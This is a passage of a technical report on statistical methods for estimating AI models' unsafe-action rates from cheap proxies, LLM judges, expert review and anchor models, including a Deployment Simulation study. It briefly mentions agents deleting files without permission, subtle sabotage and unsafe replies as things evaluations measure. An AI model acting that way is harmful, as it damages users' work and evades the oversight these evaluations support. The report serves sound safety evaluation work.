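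For the five imaginary AI models, the better proxy's prompt scores ran from 0.01 to 0.09, and the true rates from 0.08 to 0.38. If w and β are the deviations of the scores and the true rates from their respective averages, then 2w·β is 0.029 and ‖w‖² is 0.004. Because 2w·β is larger, pulling the deviations towards the proxy's is better than pulling them towards zero. If the proxy's scores were ten times as large, 2w·β would be 0.29 and ‖w‖² would be 0.40, so pulling them towards the proxy's would be worse, even though the ranking is perfect in both cases. Angle-based shrinkage can handle either scale, since the best η/λ is ten times smaller for the larger scores.

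Gu and colleagues prove that, in large samples and with the best λ and η, angle-based shrinkage is never worse than ignoring the source, because ignoring it is always an option (η = 0). But an analyst has to estimate the best λ and η. In Henderson's simulation, angle-based shrinkage did worse than ridge regression at a rank correlation of 0.68 (0.79 against 0.76) and much worse at 0.28 (0.98 against 0.86). The method also relies on the spacing of the source's scores, which a ranking leaves out. Using the spacing helped at a correlation of 0.87, where the method beat RASPER, and hurt at 0.68.

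### Learning how far to trust the source

Empirical Bayes methods work directly on a list of noisy results, one for each unit, instead of using the regression. They move each result part of the way towards a prediction, and use the whole list to decide how far. Let σ² be the average noise variance of the results and b² the average squared error of the predictions. If all results move by the same fraction, the best fraction is σ²/(σ² + b²), and the average squared error of the results falls by the same fraction.

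For the five AI models with twenty episodes each, σ² is 0.0083. The table shows how much the error would fall with different predictions if the evaluator knew the best fraction.

| Prediction for each AI model | Average squared error of prediction | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt scores as they are | 0.0435 | 16% |
| Prompt scores times ten | 0.0622 | 12% |
| True average rate for every model | 0.0116 | 42% |
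| Prompt scores on the best straight-line scale | 0.0012 | 87% |

Every row is an improvement, because the ideal fraction is small when the predictions are bad. The practical difficulty is finding that fraction. The James–Stein estimator of 1961 gives a formula for it. With m results yᵢ and predictions sᵢ fixed in advance, it moves each result by the fraction

(m − 2)σ² / Σ(yᵢ − sᵢ)².

For three or more results with normal noise of equal, known variance, this lowers the expected total error whatever the true values are and however bad the predictions. Few methods guarantee this for a small panel. The guarantee requires cautious adjustments. With the raw prompt scores, the formula moves each result about 10% of the way toward its prediction, which reduces the total squared error from 0.0262 to 0.0236. Individual results can still get worse, as C's and E's do here. The guarantee is only approximate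 for failure rates, because their noise varies from one AI model to the next.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, develop a modern version for cases where an automatic predictor scores every item and people label only some of them. In a safety evaluation, the items could be episodes, with an automatic grader scoring all of them and experts reviewing a few. For each AI model, the method first compares the grader's scores with the experts' on the episodes both have scored, and uses the comparison to remove noise from the results. It then shrinks the results towards the grader's averages, choosing the amount of shrinkage with the lowest estimated total error.

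In a test on 200 simulated problems with 20 labelled items each, the error in units of 0.001 was 3.14 using the labelled data alone, 0.27 using the method with a good predictor, and 2.50 using it with a badly flawed one. Plain shrinkage towards the flawed predictor, without the first step, had an error of 3.82, which is worse than ignoring the predictor. So even with 200 problems, learning the amount of shrinkage from data did not prevent the flawed predictor from making the estimates worse. On real product reviews with an untuned language model as the predictor, the full method cut the error from 24.3 to 8.5, but about 29% of the individual estimates did not improve.

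These methods assume that the predictions are on roughly the right scale. *Simultaneous estimation of normal means with side information* (Zhao, 2019) drops this assumption. Its ideal rule estimates each unit's value as a weighted average of all the units' true values, giving most weight to units whose true values make the observed pair of results likely. If AI models with high proxy scores tend to have moderate target rates, the rule uses that pattern, whatever its shape. The true values are unknown, so Zhao estimates the rule from the data and proves that its error approaches the ideal rule's error as the number of units grows. The main application is to genes, which number in the thousands.

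Adding proxies improves the ideal estimation rule but makes it harder to learn. *Empirical Bayes Estimation with Side Information* (Luo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) shows that its flexible estimator approaches the ideal more slowly with each additional source of information. An evaluator with 20 AI models and five proxies may therefore get better estimates by first combining the proxies into one score.

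One can also assume that the proxy is wrong in some simple way. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) proves that averaging a proxy-based estimate with a target-based one can improve on the better of the two by at most a constant factor. Correcting the proxy can do far better, but only if a few features explain its errors. On a hotel-booking site, for instance, customers clicked on more expensive hotels than they were willing to book, and price accounted for nearly all of the difference between clicks and bookings.

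### From patients to AI models

RASPER's terms translate to a panel of AI models as follows.

| In RASPER | In a panel |
|---|---|
| Patient i | AI model i |
| Outcome Yᵢ | Failure rate on the target evaluation |
| Established risk model | Proxy evaluation |
| Rank rᵢ | Place in the proxy's ranking, with 1 for the safest |
| Characteristics xᵢ | Features such as size, developer and release date |
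| Weights β | How the failure rate varies with those features |
| Ridge strength α | Pull towards the panel's average |
| Penalty strength λ | Trust in the proxy's order |

A patient's age and blood results plausibly explain much of the risk, but an AI model's size and release date may be poor predictors of whether it takes unsafe actions. Two AI models with the same characteristics would also get the same estimate, even if one had failed far more often.

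The evaluator could instead give each AI model its own free estimate, as isotonic regression does, but this causes two problems. Leave-one-out cross-validation no longer works as Henderson describes it, because removing both an AI model's results and its rank leaves only the ridge term to determine its estimate. The evaluator has to either keep that AI model's proxy rank in the penalty and remove only its target results, or hold out some episodes from every AI model. In logistic regression, Henderson's default for ν also fails if an AI model has no failures, because its unpenalised log-odds are minus infinity.

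Free estimates also make the penalty act in jumps. The five AI models show this when the loss is half the squared error, there is no ridge term and ν is tiny. The worse proxy ranks them A, C, D, E, B. As λ rises from zero, the estimates stay the same until λ reaches about 0.03, when E and B pool at 0.275. D joins them at about 0.08, which gives the same result as the order constraint. With the better proxy, the estimates stay the same until λ reaches about 0.12, when B pools with C, and D with E.

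At λ = 0.1, the evaluator would therefore follow the worse proxy completely and ignore the better one. The penalty depends on how far the estimates have to move, and by chance the observed rates have to move less to fit the worse proxy's order. A small λ isn't necessarily the cautious choice either. The total squared error is 0.0262 without the worse proxy and 0.0339 with its order fully imposed, but 0.0360 with its order partly imposed. A larger ν or some shared features would make the changes more gradual, but no value of λ is safe for every proxy, so the evaluator has to learn λ from the data.

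### Tuning on 10 to 30 AI models

Henderson's results suggest that a ranking is worth using when it correlates well enough with the target results. In the first simulation, RASPER beat ridge regression in every setting with a rank correlation above 0.5 and lost in every setting below 0.3. It is hard to distinguish these two cases with a small panel. When two rankings are unrelated, Spearman's coefficient still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n AI models, which is 0.33 for 10 models and 0.19 for 30. An observed coefficient of 0.4 from 10 AI models could therefore come from a useful proxy or a useless one, even before accounting for noise in the target results.

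Cross-validation doesn't avoid this, since it relies on the same few units. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* reports a simulation study in which the chosen λ became more uncertain as samples shrank.

The values of λ varied widely across 500 simulated datasets of each size, and using ten folds instead of five made almost no difference. Henderson gives the same warning about small studies and tries AIC, a criterion that penalises complexity without holding out data. AIC did worse than cross-validation in all 11 settings.

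In one of the nonlinear simulations, with a rank correlation of 0.35, RASPER and ridge regression both had errors 5% higher than least squares. The tuning grid included zero for both λ and α, which would have given least squares exactly, so the extra error presumably comes from choosing the wrong values.

Small samples can also bias the choice of penalty. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* explains that cross-validation fits each trial model on less data than the final model. Smaller datasets need more shrinkage, so the chosen penalty tends to be too strong. The paper's remedy is to build a larger dataset by resampling with replacement, so that each trial model is fitted to as many observations as the final one.

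Leave-one-out cross-validation uses nearly all the data in each trial fit. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) finds that, under standard conditions, it is also generally the least variable form of K-fold cross-validation, contrary to a common belief. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) adds that this depends on how much one observation can change the fit. A rank penalty that acts in jumps makes the fit sensitive to single observations. The same guide warns against counting related observations as independent. Versions of one AI model are closely related, so the evaluator should leave out the whole family at once. Even 20 AI models from five developers may provide little more than five independent units.

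Holding out episodes is more promising when the aim is only to improve estimates for AI models already in the panel. Twenty AI models with 20 episodes each provide 400 episodes, and the test measures whether the proxy's ranking improves the estimates for those 20 models. It doesn't show whether the ranking would help with a new model, and the estimates can improve on average even if the proxy ranks one dangerous model as safe.

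Searching a fine grid of λ values is therefore hard to justify with 10 to 30 AI models. An evaluator could compare three or four values, including zero, and keep zero unless another value reduces the held-out error by clearly more than its standard error. If the proxy's scores are roughly on the target's scale, the evaluator can use the James–Stein formula instead of searching.

The smallest target samples in studies of these methods are larger than most panels, apart from Henderson's 79 patients, for whom there is no measure of accuracy. Gu and colleagues used 50 observations, and Li and Ignatiadis used 200 problems. Henderson doesn't report the sample size of the simulations. No one seems to have published a test of a rank penalty on AI safety evaluations either. A developer that has run many episodes on a few dozen AI models could do this fairly easily. It could draw twenty episodes from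 each model, apply ridge regression, the order constraint and the rank penalty, and compare the estimates with the rates from all the remaining episodes.

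## How can a ranking help choose which cases get the costly test?

A cheap ranking can also help an evaluator test a single AI model. Suppose the evaluator has thousands of transcripts of the model's agent runs and wants to estimate its mean failure rate. Only an expert can determine whether a transcript contains an unsafe action, and the budget covers a hundred expert readings. An automatic judge, usually another language model, can score every transcript for a few cents each. If the evaluator uses the judge's ranking only to choose which transcripts the experts read, the estimated failure rate stays unbiased however bad the judge is, unlike estimates that pool information across models.

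### Ranked set sampling

McIntyre proposed the basic method in 1952 for estimating pasture yields, because cutting and weighing the grass on a plot takes much longer than looking at it. *Ranked Set Sampling* (1995), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, illustrates the method by estimating the average height of students at a university. A researcher who can measure only three students invites three at random to breakfast and measures the one who looks shortest. The researcher then invites three others to lunch and measures the one who looks in the middle, and three more to dinner and measures the one who looks tallest. This procedure is much less likely than simple random sampling to produce a sample of three short people.

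With episodes, the steps are:

1. Draw k episodes at random, where k is the set size.
2. Rank them from least to most suspicious by the judge's scores.
3. Send only the lowest-ranked episode to an expert.
4. Draw a new set and send its second-lowest episode, and so on until the k-th set supplies its highest.
5. Repeat the whole cycle until the budget runs out, then average the verdicts, counting 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

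Each set is a random sample, and ranking only rearranges it. Let μₕ be the chance that the episode in rank h is a failure, and μ the model's true failure rate. A set of k random episodes contains kμ failures on average, and adding up the ranks must give the same total, so

(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₖ)/k = μ.

The method measures cases from every rank equally often, so its average also has the expected value μ. The EPA guide credits Dell and Clutter with showing in 1972 that, whatever the ranking errors, the estimate is unbiased and at least as precise as one from a simple random sample with the same number of measurements. But the evaluator must decide which rank to measure before seeing the set, because an expert who skims five transcripts and picks the most interesting one reintroduces bias.

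Wolfe (2004), in *Ranked Set Sampling*, derives the gain in precision. With σ² for the variance of a single verdict, one cycle of k readings has variance

σ²/k − Σ(μₕ − μ)²/k².

The first term is the variance of a simple random sample of k episodes. The second term grows as the ranking better separates risky episodes from safe ones. If the judge ranks at random, every μₕ equals μ, so the second term is zero and the variance is the same as for a simple random sample. A judge that ranks episodes in exactly the reverse order is as useful as one that ranks them correctly, because the deviations of μₕ from μ are the same but in the opposite order.

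### Rare failures limit the gain

Suppose the model fails in 10% of episodes and the judge always ranks failures above safe episodes. In a set of two, the higher-ranked episode is a failure unless both are safe, so its probability of being a failure is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The lower-ranked one is a failure only if both are, so its probability is 0.1² = 0.01. The variances of these verdicts, 0.19 × 0.81 and 0.01 × 0.99, average 0.0819, compared with 0.09 for a random episode. The variance gain is 0.09/0.0819 = 1.10, so 100 readings give about the same precision as 110 random ones. With sets of five, the same calculation gives a gain of 1.38.

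According to the EPA guide, the gain from ranking sets of k cannot exceed (k + 1)/2, which is 1.5 for sets of two and 3 for sets of five. Rare failures keep the gain well below that limit, because 59% of sets of five contain no failure, and ranking five safe episodes provides no information. For sets of five, the gain would be 2.03 at a failure rate of 50% but only 1.04 at a rate of 1%. Real judges also make mistakes, which reduce the gain. If the judge identified the failure in only 80% of the pairs that contain exactly one, the gain from sets of two would drop from 1.10 to 1.03.

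The method works better for outcomes that vary continuously. The EPA guide describes a study by Halls and Dell (1966), who estimated the weight of edible plants in a Texas forest using sets of three plots. Ranking roughly halved the variance of the estimated weight of browse (leaves and twigs), from 4.55 to 2.18. This is close to the best possible result because Halls and Dell ranked the plots by their true weights. A range professional and a woods worker also ranked the plots by eye, and their rankings were almost the same.

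The extra episodes cost money too. Suppose an expert reading costs $5, a judge's score 5 cents and an agent run $1. If the transcripts already exist, using sets of five raises the cost per reading from $5 to $5.25, which is worth it for up to 38% more information. If the evaluator has to run the agent for each episode, the cost rises from $6 to $10.25, and it would be better to spend the money on reading more randomly chosen episodes. When the run itself is the costly test, the proxy has to rank tasks before the full run, for instance from a shortened run.

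### Reading more of the suspicious episodes

Low-ranked episodes seldom contain failures, so reading them as often as the others seems wasteful. Chen, Stasny and Wolfe (2006), in *Unbalanced Ranked Set Sampling for Estimating a Population Proportion*, report that equal allocation beats simple random sampling for yes-or-no outcomes but is not the best choice in general. The usual alternative is Neyman allocation, which assigns readings to each rank in proportion to the standard deviation of its verdicts. With sets of two and perfect ranking, those standard deviations are 0.39 and 0.10, so about 80% of readings go to the higher rank. The gain over simple random sampling rises from 1.10 under equal allocation to 1.49 under Neyman allocation, and for sets of five it rises from 1.38 to 2.89.

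The evaluator then has to average the verdicts within each rank and give every rank equal weight. Counting failures among all the episodes read would give a rate of about 0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.154 instead of 0.10.

Unlike equal allocation, unequal allocation can do worse than simple random sampling, as Moon and Ahn (2025), in *generalRSS*, and *Ranked Set Sampling for a Population Proportion* (2012) both warn. If the judge in the example ranked at random, the 80–20 split would give a variance 56% higher than a simple random sample. If it ranked backwards, the variance would more than double, so the direction of the ranking now matters. Moon and Ahn's software can calculate an allocation for yes-or-no outcomes, but it assumes perfect ranking, which an evaluator has most reason to doubt. A milder split is safer. Sending 65% of readings to the higher rank gives a gain of 1.36 if the ranking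 is perfect and raises the variance by only 10% if it is random.

### Sorting the whole pool

Larger sets carry more information, but Wolfe points out that they also cause more ranking errors. The EPA guide suggests sets of three or four. This advice suits people ranking by eye, but an automatic judge that scores each transcript separately can sort ten thousand as easily as three. The evaluator can then cut the sorted list into equal blocks, called strata, and have experts read a random sample from each. The average of the strata's failure rates is an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, even if the ranking is poor, because the selection within each stratum is random and the strata have known sizes.

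The table compares variance gains for a failure rate of 10% and a perfect ranking.

| Number of ranks or strata | Ranked sets, equal allocation | Ranked sets, Neyman allocation | Strata from the whole pool, equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.89 | 1.80 |

Sorting the whole pool is better with equal allocation because the top fifth always contains all the failures, whereas a random set of five may contain none or several. Ranked sets are still useful if the judge can compare only a few transcripts at a time, or if episodes arrive in small batches.

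An imperfect judge gives much smaller gains here too. Suppose the failure rates in the five strata, from most to least suspicious, are 30%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%. Although the most suspicious fifth of cases contains 60% of the failures, the gain is only 1.14 with equal allocation and 1.36 with the best possible allocation.

An evaluator whose experts have already read a random sample can still use a ranking afterwards. The evaluator ranks each of these episodes against a few unread ones, then averages within ranks as before. *Inference on a Distribution Function from Ranked Set Samples* (2013) examines this approach alongside ranked set sampling. The simple average over ranks stays unbiased even when the ranking contains errors. The paper also tests two estimators that assume a perfect ranking. They were more precise in most places when the ranking was nearly perfect (a correlation of 0.95),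 but ranking errors can bias both, and one lost its advantage at a correlation of 0.9.

### Prediction-powered inference

The methods so far use the judge's ranking to organise the sample. Prediction-powered inference puts the judge's scores into the estimate itself and uses expert verdicts to correct them. Li and Ignatiadis used the same correction before shrinking their estimates. In its plain form, the estimate is

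judge's average over all episodes + average of (expert verdict − judge's score) over the episodes experts read.

If the judge overstates the failure rate, the second term is negative and cancels the excess on average. This requires that the experts read a random sample and that the judge was not trained on these episodes.

Suppose the judge flags 30% of 10,000 transcripts. Experts read 100 other transcripts chosen at random and find 12 failures. The judge flagged 26 of those 100, including 11 of the 12 failures. The plain estimate is 0.30 + (0.12 − 0.26) = 0.16. This estimate is unbiased but poor, because the difference between the experts' verdict and the judge's flag has a variance of 0.140, compared with 0.106 for the verdict alone. The judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

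The remedy is a coefficient, λ, that controls how strongly the judge's scores count. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the tuned version, which can be written as

experts' average + λ × (judge's average over all episodes − judge's average over the episodes experts read).

In the example, the experts' sample happened to contain fewer flagged episodes than the pool (26% against 30%), so it probably contained slightly too few failures as well. The coefficient turns the gap in flags into a correction to the failure rate. If the judge can score unlimited episodes, only the noise in (verdict − λ × score) remains, and its variance is

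σ² − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of the scores.

The best λ is the covariance divided by the variance of the scores. With this λ, the variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and scores across episodes. In the example, λ is 0.41, the estimate is 0.12 + 0.41 × 0.04 = 0.136, and ρ is 0.55. The variance falls to 69% of its original value, so the hundred readings give about the same precision as 144 readings without the adjustment.

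Only the square of ρ affects the gain. If a judge gave lower scores to unsafe episodes, λ would be negative but the gain would be the same, as long as the evaluator knew the direction or had enough verdicts to estimate it. Doubling the judge's scores would change λ but not the gain, and adding ten to each score would change neither.

When a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned method is equivalent to stratification. Experts found failures in 11 of the 26 flagged episodes and 1 of the 74 others. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the pool gives 0.30 × 11/26 + 0.70 × 1/74 = 0.136, the same estimate as before.

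The spacing of a judge's scores affects ρ, so a perfect ranking may not give a high correlation. If the model fails in 10% of episodes and the evaluator uses each episode's rank in the pool as its score, ρ² is only 0.27 even when every failure ranks above every safe episode. This is because a straight line through the ranks fits badly when all the failures are in the top tenth. The gain is 1.37, compared with 1.80 from dividing the same ranking into five strata.

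### A test on agent transcripts

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for these methods, and includes a May 2026 case study on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents in five areas, such as finance and programming. Experts have labelled each conversation by whether the agent's behaviour poses a security risk, and the true rate of risky conversations is 52.5%. The judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged about 65.5% as risky, which is 13 percentage points too many. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels.

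They then hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the rate in five ways, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Protocol | Average width of 90% interval | Equivalent number of expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.164 | 100 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.137 | 143 |
| The same, with active sampling | 0.135 | 148 |
| The same, stratified by area | 0.131 | 157 |
| Judge only | 0.066 | None (invalid) |

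Active sampling is more likely to send an episode to the experts when the judge's reported confidence in its verdict is low. Each label is then weighted by the inverse of its episode's chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The stratified protocol applies this weighting separately in each of the five areas.

The intervals from all four protocols with expert labels contained the true rate about as often as they should. The judge-only interval was the narrowest, typically running from about 0.62 to 0.69, but it missed the true rate, so an evaluator who compared only widths would choose the worst method.

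The formula predicts that a correlation of 0.59 would make 100 labels worth 153 if the judge could score unlimited conversations. With only 468 other conversations, it predicts about 140, which is close to the 143 observed.

About half the R-Judge conversations are risky, so the study provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a hundred episodes. Martinon and colleagues stratified by subject area and did not try stratifying by the judge's ranking. They advise at least 50 labels per stratum for this kind of interval, but the case study averaged 20. The intervals were still reliable, perhaps because failures were so common. With a failure rate of 1%, most strata with 20 labels would have no failures among them, and the usual formula would then give those strata a variance of zero.

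### How much can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that when experts give yes-or-no judgments on a random sample, no unbiased estimate using the same verdicts and scores can exceed the tuned method's gain of 1/(1 − ρ²). A gain of two therefore requires a correlation ρ of at least 0.71, and a gain of ten requires at least 0.95.

They also show that a gain above two is impossible if the judge agrees with the experts in no more episodes than the evaluated model behaves correctly in, because ρ² is then at most 0.5. The proof assumes that the judge and experts agree in at least 50% of episodes. In the earlier example, the model was safe in 88 of the 100 episodes and the judge agreed with the experts on 84, so the limit applies. The actual gain was 1.44.

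When failures are rare, even a small rate of disagreement limits the gain. If a model is safe in 99% of episodes, the gain can exceed two only if the judge agrees with experts on more than 99% of them. For that model, a judge that catches 90% of failures and flags only 1% of safe episodes agrees with the experts 98.9% of the time, and the gain is 1.73. A judge that never flags anything would agree 99% of the time but save no expert readings. Agreement rates, which developers often cite in support of automatic judges, are therefore a poor guide to how many expert readings a judge can save.

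Dorner and colleagues measured the possible gains on a knowledge test, MMLU, and a chatbot comparison, MT-Bench. With yes-or-no judgments, gains stayed below a factor of two except when strong judges assessed a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities helped somewhat, but gains still stayed below two when the evaluated model was better than the judge. Earlier studies they reviewed found gains that rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%, and the R-Judge results fit that pattern. The models in these experiments are now old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so better judges don't remove it if the evaluated models improve too.

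A judge can do better if judging is much easier than the task. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises to four for a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model. Such a judge seems plausible for some safety tests, since it may be easier to notice that an agent deleted a file without permission than to stop an agent from ever doing so. It seems less likely for subtle sabotage.

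Choosing which episodes to evaluate can reduce the number of evaluations needed more than adding the judge's scores to the estimate does. *CELEUS* (2026) does both. At each step it picks an episode at random, with known probabilities that favour episodes where the judge's score is likely to be wrong, and corrects the estimate for the uneven selection. It reached a chosen precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than earlier methods, and with 10–23% fewer than a version of the same method without the judge's scores.

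The method also lets the evaluator check the interval after every verdict and stop once it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee under repeated checking, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleading result. The method's interval must be wider if the aim is to estimate the failure rate on future episodes and not just those in the pool. For a pool of N episodes, the correction adds √(ln(2/α)/2N) to each side, where α is the share of the error allowance assigned to it. If α is 0.025, this is 6 percentage points for a pool the size of R-Judge and 1.5 points for a pool of 10,000.

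### Why people have to keep checking

More judge scores can't make up for too few expert readings. In the example with 100 readings, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points even if the judge scores a million more transcripts. The remaining error comes from the correction, which only expert readings can make more precise.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, prove a related result for public leaderboards, where people compare two models' answers and the platform decides which pair to show next. A platform may want to show some pairs rarely, for instance because one model is expensive to run. If the chance of showing a pair falls towards zero as the rounds go on, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep the usual pace, in which four times as many rounds halve the error. A fixed judge doesn't change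 this, however many prompts it scores. The estimate may still improve, but more slowly.

The exception is a judge that reproduces every human verdict exactly, because the correction is then always zero and the platform needs no human feedback. Sargent and colleagues consider this unrealistic because people's preferences are noisy, so even an excellent judge can't predict every choice. Expert verdicts on unsafe actions may be less noisy than preferences between chatbots. But an evaluator can only learn whether a judge is perfect by comparing it with experts, and a judge that matched them on every past episode may still make mistakes on the next model, which is a reason to audit models after approval too.

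Under the theorem, the rate of human checking can be low but not zero. Sargent and colleagues give a procedure that estimates how far a platform can reduce its random comparisons without losing precision compared with using human feedback alone. The better the judge predicts human verdicts, the lower this minimum rate. In their synthetic experiments, the procedure cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

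## When are ranks not enough, so that calibration is needed?

The five imaginary models have true unsafe-action rates of 0.08, 0.16, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.38. If every rate were a hundred times smaller, the models would still be in the same order, but even the worst would fail in fewer than four episodes out of a thousand. A perfect proxy gives the same ranking in both cases, so an evaluator who has only the ranking can't tell which case is real.

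Any strictly increasing function g preserves order, so replacing each target rate θ with g(θ) leaves every rank, and both rank coefficients, unchanged. For any safety limit between 0 and 1, one such function puts all the rates below the limit and another puts them all above it. A rule that uses only ranks produces the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them, no matter how many models are tested or how long the proxy is run.

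### Four decisions

The table shows how the answers to four questions change under two increasing functions, dividing the rates by a hundred and squaring them.

| Question | Original rates | Divided by 100 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is safest? | A | A | A |
| Which models exceed a limit of 0.10? | B, C, D, E | None | D, E |
| How many of C's next million episodes will be unsafe? | 220,000 | 2,200 | 48,400 |
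| Which is the bigger improvement, from E's rate to D's or from C's to B's? | Equal | Equal | E's to D's |

A ranking is enough to choose the safest model if only safety matters. If the safest model is also slower or more expensive than another, a developer has to weigh those drawbacks against how much safer it is, which the ranking doesn't show.

To apply a limit, an evaluator needs to know where in the ranking the rates cross it. Forecasting incidents requires the rates themselves, because the expected number of unsafe episodes is the rate times the number of episodes. Comparing two improvements requires the spacing of the rates but not their overall level. Dividing the rates by a hundred leaves the two improvements equal, whereas squaring the rates makes one nearly twice as large as the other (4.2 percentage points against 2.3).

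### Anchors

An anchor is a model that the evaluator has measured accurately on the target. Anchors link the proxy's ranks to target levels. Suppose the evaluator knows that A's rate is 0.08 and E's is 0.38. If the better proxy's order is correct, the rates of B, C and D must lie between these values. Measuring C at 0.22 then narrows B to 0.08–0.22 and D to 0.22–0.38. These bounds don't depend on the proxy's scale.

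The limit determines whether these ranges are narrow enough. At a limit of 0.25, B passes but D remains uncertain, and at 0.10, D fails but B remains uncertain.

An evaluator who only wants to know which models exceed a limit can start with the middle model in the ranking as an anchor. If that model exceeds the limit, so does every model the proxy ranks as less safe, and the evaluator next picks the middle model among the safer ones. Each anchor roughly halves the number of models still in doubt, so thirty models need at most five anchors and a hundred need at most seven.

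However, each anchor requires many episodes. Measuring C's rate with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 430, compared with the twenty each model ran in the original example. Any error in an anchor also shifts the ranges of the models next to it.

A wrong order does more damage. The worse proxy ranks the models A, C, D, E, B. An evaluator who measured only A and B, the two ends of that ranking, would find rates of 0.08 and 0.16 and wrongly conclude that C, D and E lie between them, when all three are above 0.16. Measuring any one of the three would reveal the mistake. It is therefore worth placing at least one anchor in the middle of the ranking, even when the two ends seem to be enough.

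### Three ways to recalibrate

If the evaluator uses the proxy's scores as well as its ranks, a few anchors can give point estimates instead of ranges. The better proxy's scores were 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. The table compares three ways of converting them to target rates, with the anchors in bold.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
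| Intercept shift | 0.08 | 0.16 | **0.22** | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Linear fit | **0.08** | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | **0.38** |
| Isotonic curve | **0.08** | 0.08–0.22 | **0.22** | 0.22–0.38 | **0.38** |

An **intercept shift** multiplies every model's odds of failure by the same number, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a failure rate p. This adds a constant to their log odds. C's odds are 0.031 on the proxy and 0.282 on the target, so using C as the anchor gives a multiplier of 9.1. The method needs only one anchor, but it assumes that the same multiplier is right for all models. That is nearly true for A to D, but the right multiplier for E is 6.2, so the shift overestimates E's rate by nine percentage points. If the evaluator had used E as the anchor, the estimates for the other four would all have been too low.

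A **linear fit** also estimates a slope, so it needs at least two anchors. With A and E as anchors, the line is

log odds on target = 1.49 + 0.86 × log odds on proxy.

This assumes a straight line on the log-odds scale. Because E doesn't follow the pattern of the other models, the line is too low in between. With a limit of 0.30, the evaluator would wrongly pass D.

An **isotonic curve** assumes only that the target rate never falls as the proxy score rises. The ranges it gives are always right if the order is right, but the evaluator needs an anchor close to any level that matters.

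An intercept shift has only one unknown, so the evaluator can also estimate it from noisy results for the whole panel, without an accurate anchor. The models failed 24 of their 100 episodes in total. A multiplier of 8.5 makes the average predicted rate 0.24, and the resulting estimates have a total squared error of 0.0063, compared with 0.0262 for the raw results.

Cao and Tian (2026), in *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction*, use this kind of shift to apply a mortality model from one group of breast cancer patients to another. A model from one group may correctly describe how risk rises with tumour size in the other but overstate everyone's risk, so they borrow the shape of the effects and the level of risk separately. With 250 training patients from the new group, their method had the lowest average prediction error of nine methods at three, four and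 five years. Few AI panels are close to that size, which is a reason to prefer the simplest correction.

Cao and Tian also describe a problem with recalibrating a single score. Patients with the same score get the same updated risk, even if the outside model overstates the importance of one risk factor and understates another. Recalibration likewise gives AI models with the same prompt score the same updated estimate.

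### Beyond the last anchor

Suppose a sixth model scores 0.20 on the prompts, worse than E. The evaluator learns from the ranking only that the model's target rate is at least 0.38. The intercept shift gives 0.70 and the linear fit gives 0.58, and the evaluator has no target results at that level to help choose between them.

Extrapolation is less of a problem at the safe end. A model that ranks safer than A must have a rate below 0.08, which may be all the evaluator needs to know. But developers often test a new model because it is more capable than earlier ones, so on tests of dangerous capabilities it will often rank as more dangerous than every anchor.

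In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested recalibration by forecasting how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. One proxy was a set of challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the prompts about violence, but the rate in real use was 13.7 per 100,000 replies, about 1,200 times lower. To correct for this difference, the researchers used a straight line relating the logarithms of the two rates, fitted to three earlier models separately for each of nine categories.

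The line failed badly in two categories. For non-violent wrongdoing, the three anchors gave unsafe replies to between 7.7% and 16.3% of the prompts, but GPT-5.4 gave none. Extending the line that far down gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, none of the anchors gave any unsafe replies, so the forecast depended entirely on how the researchers adjusted for zero counts. The forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 4.6.

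In a third category, violent wrongdoing, the three anchors give a downward-sloping line, so a model that did worse on the prompts would get a lower forecast for real use. With only three anchors, chance can easily reverse the slope. Forecasts were much better in some other categories, such as violence (12.1 against 13.7) and self-harm (4.5 against 3.7).

### Deployment Simulation

Williams and colleagues' main method, Deployment Simulation, avoids recalibration by using a proxy that is already on the target's scale. OpenAI published it in June 2026. It works like this:

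1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automatic grader to check every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

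The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results from real use, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. Since the same grader produces both the forecast and the result, the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that the grader makes in both.

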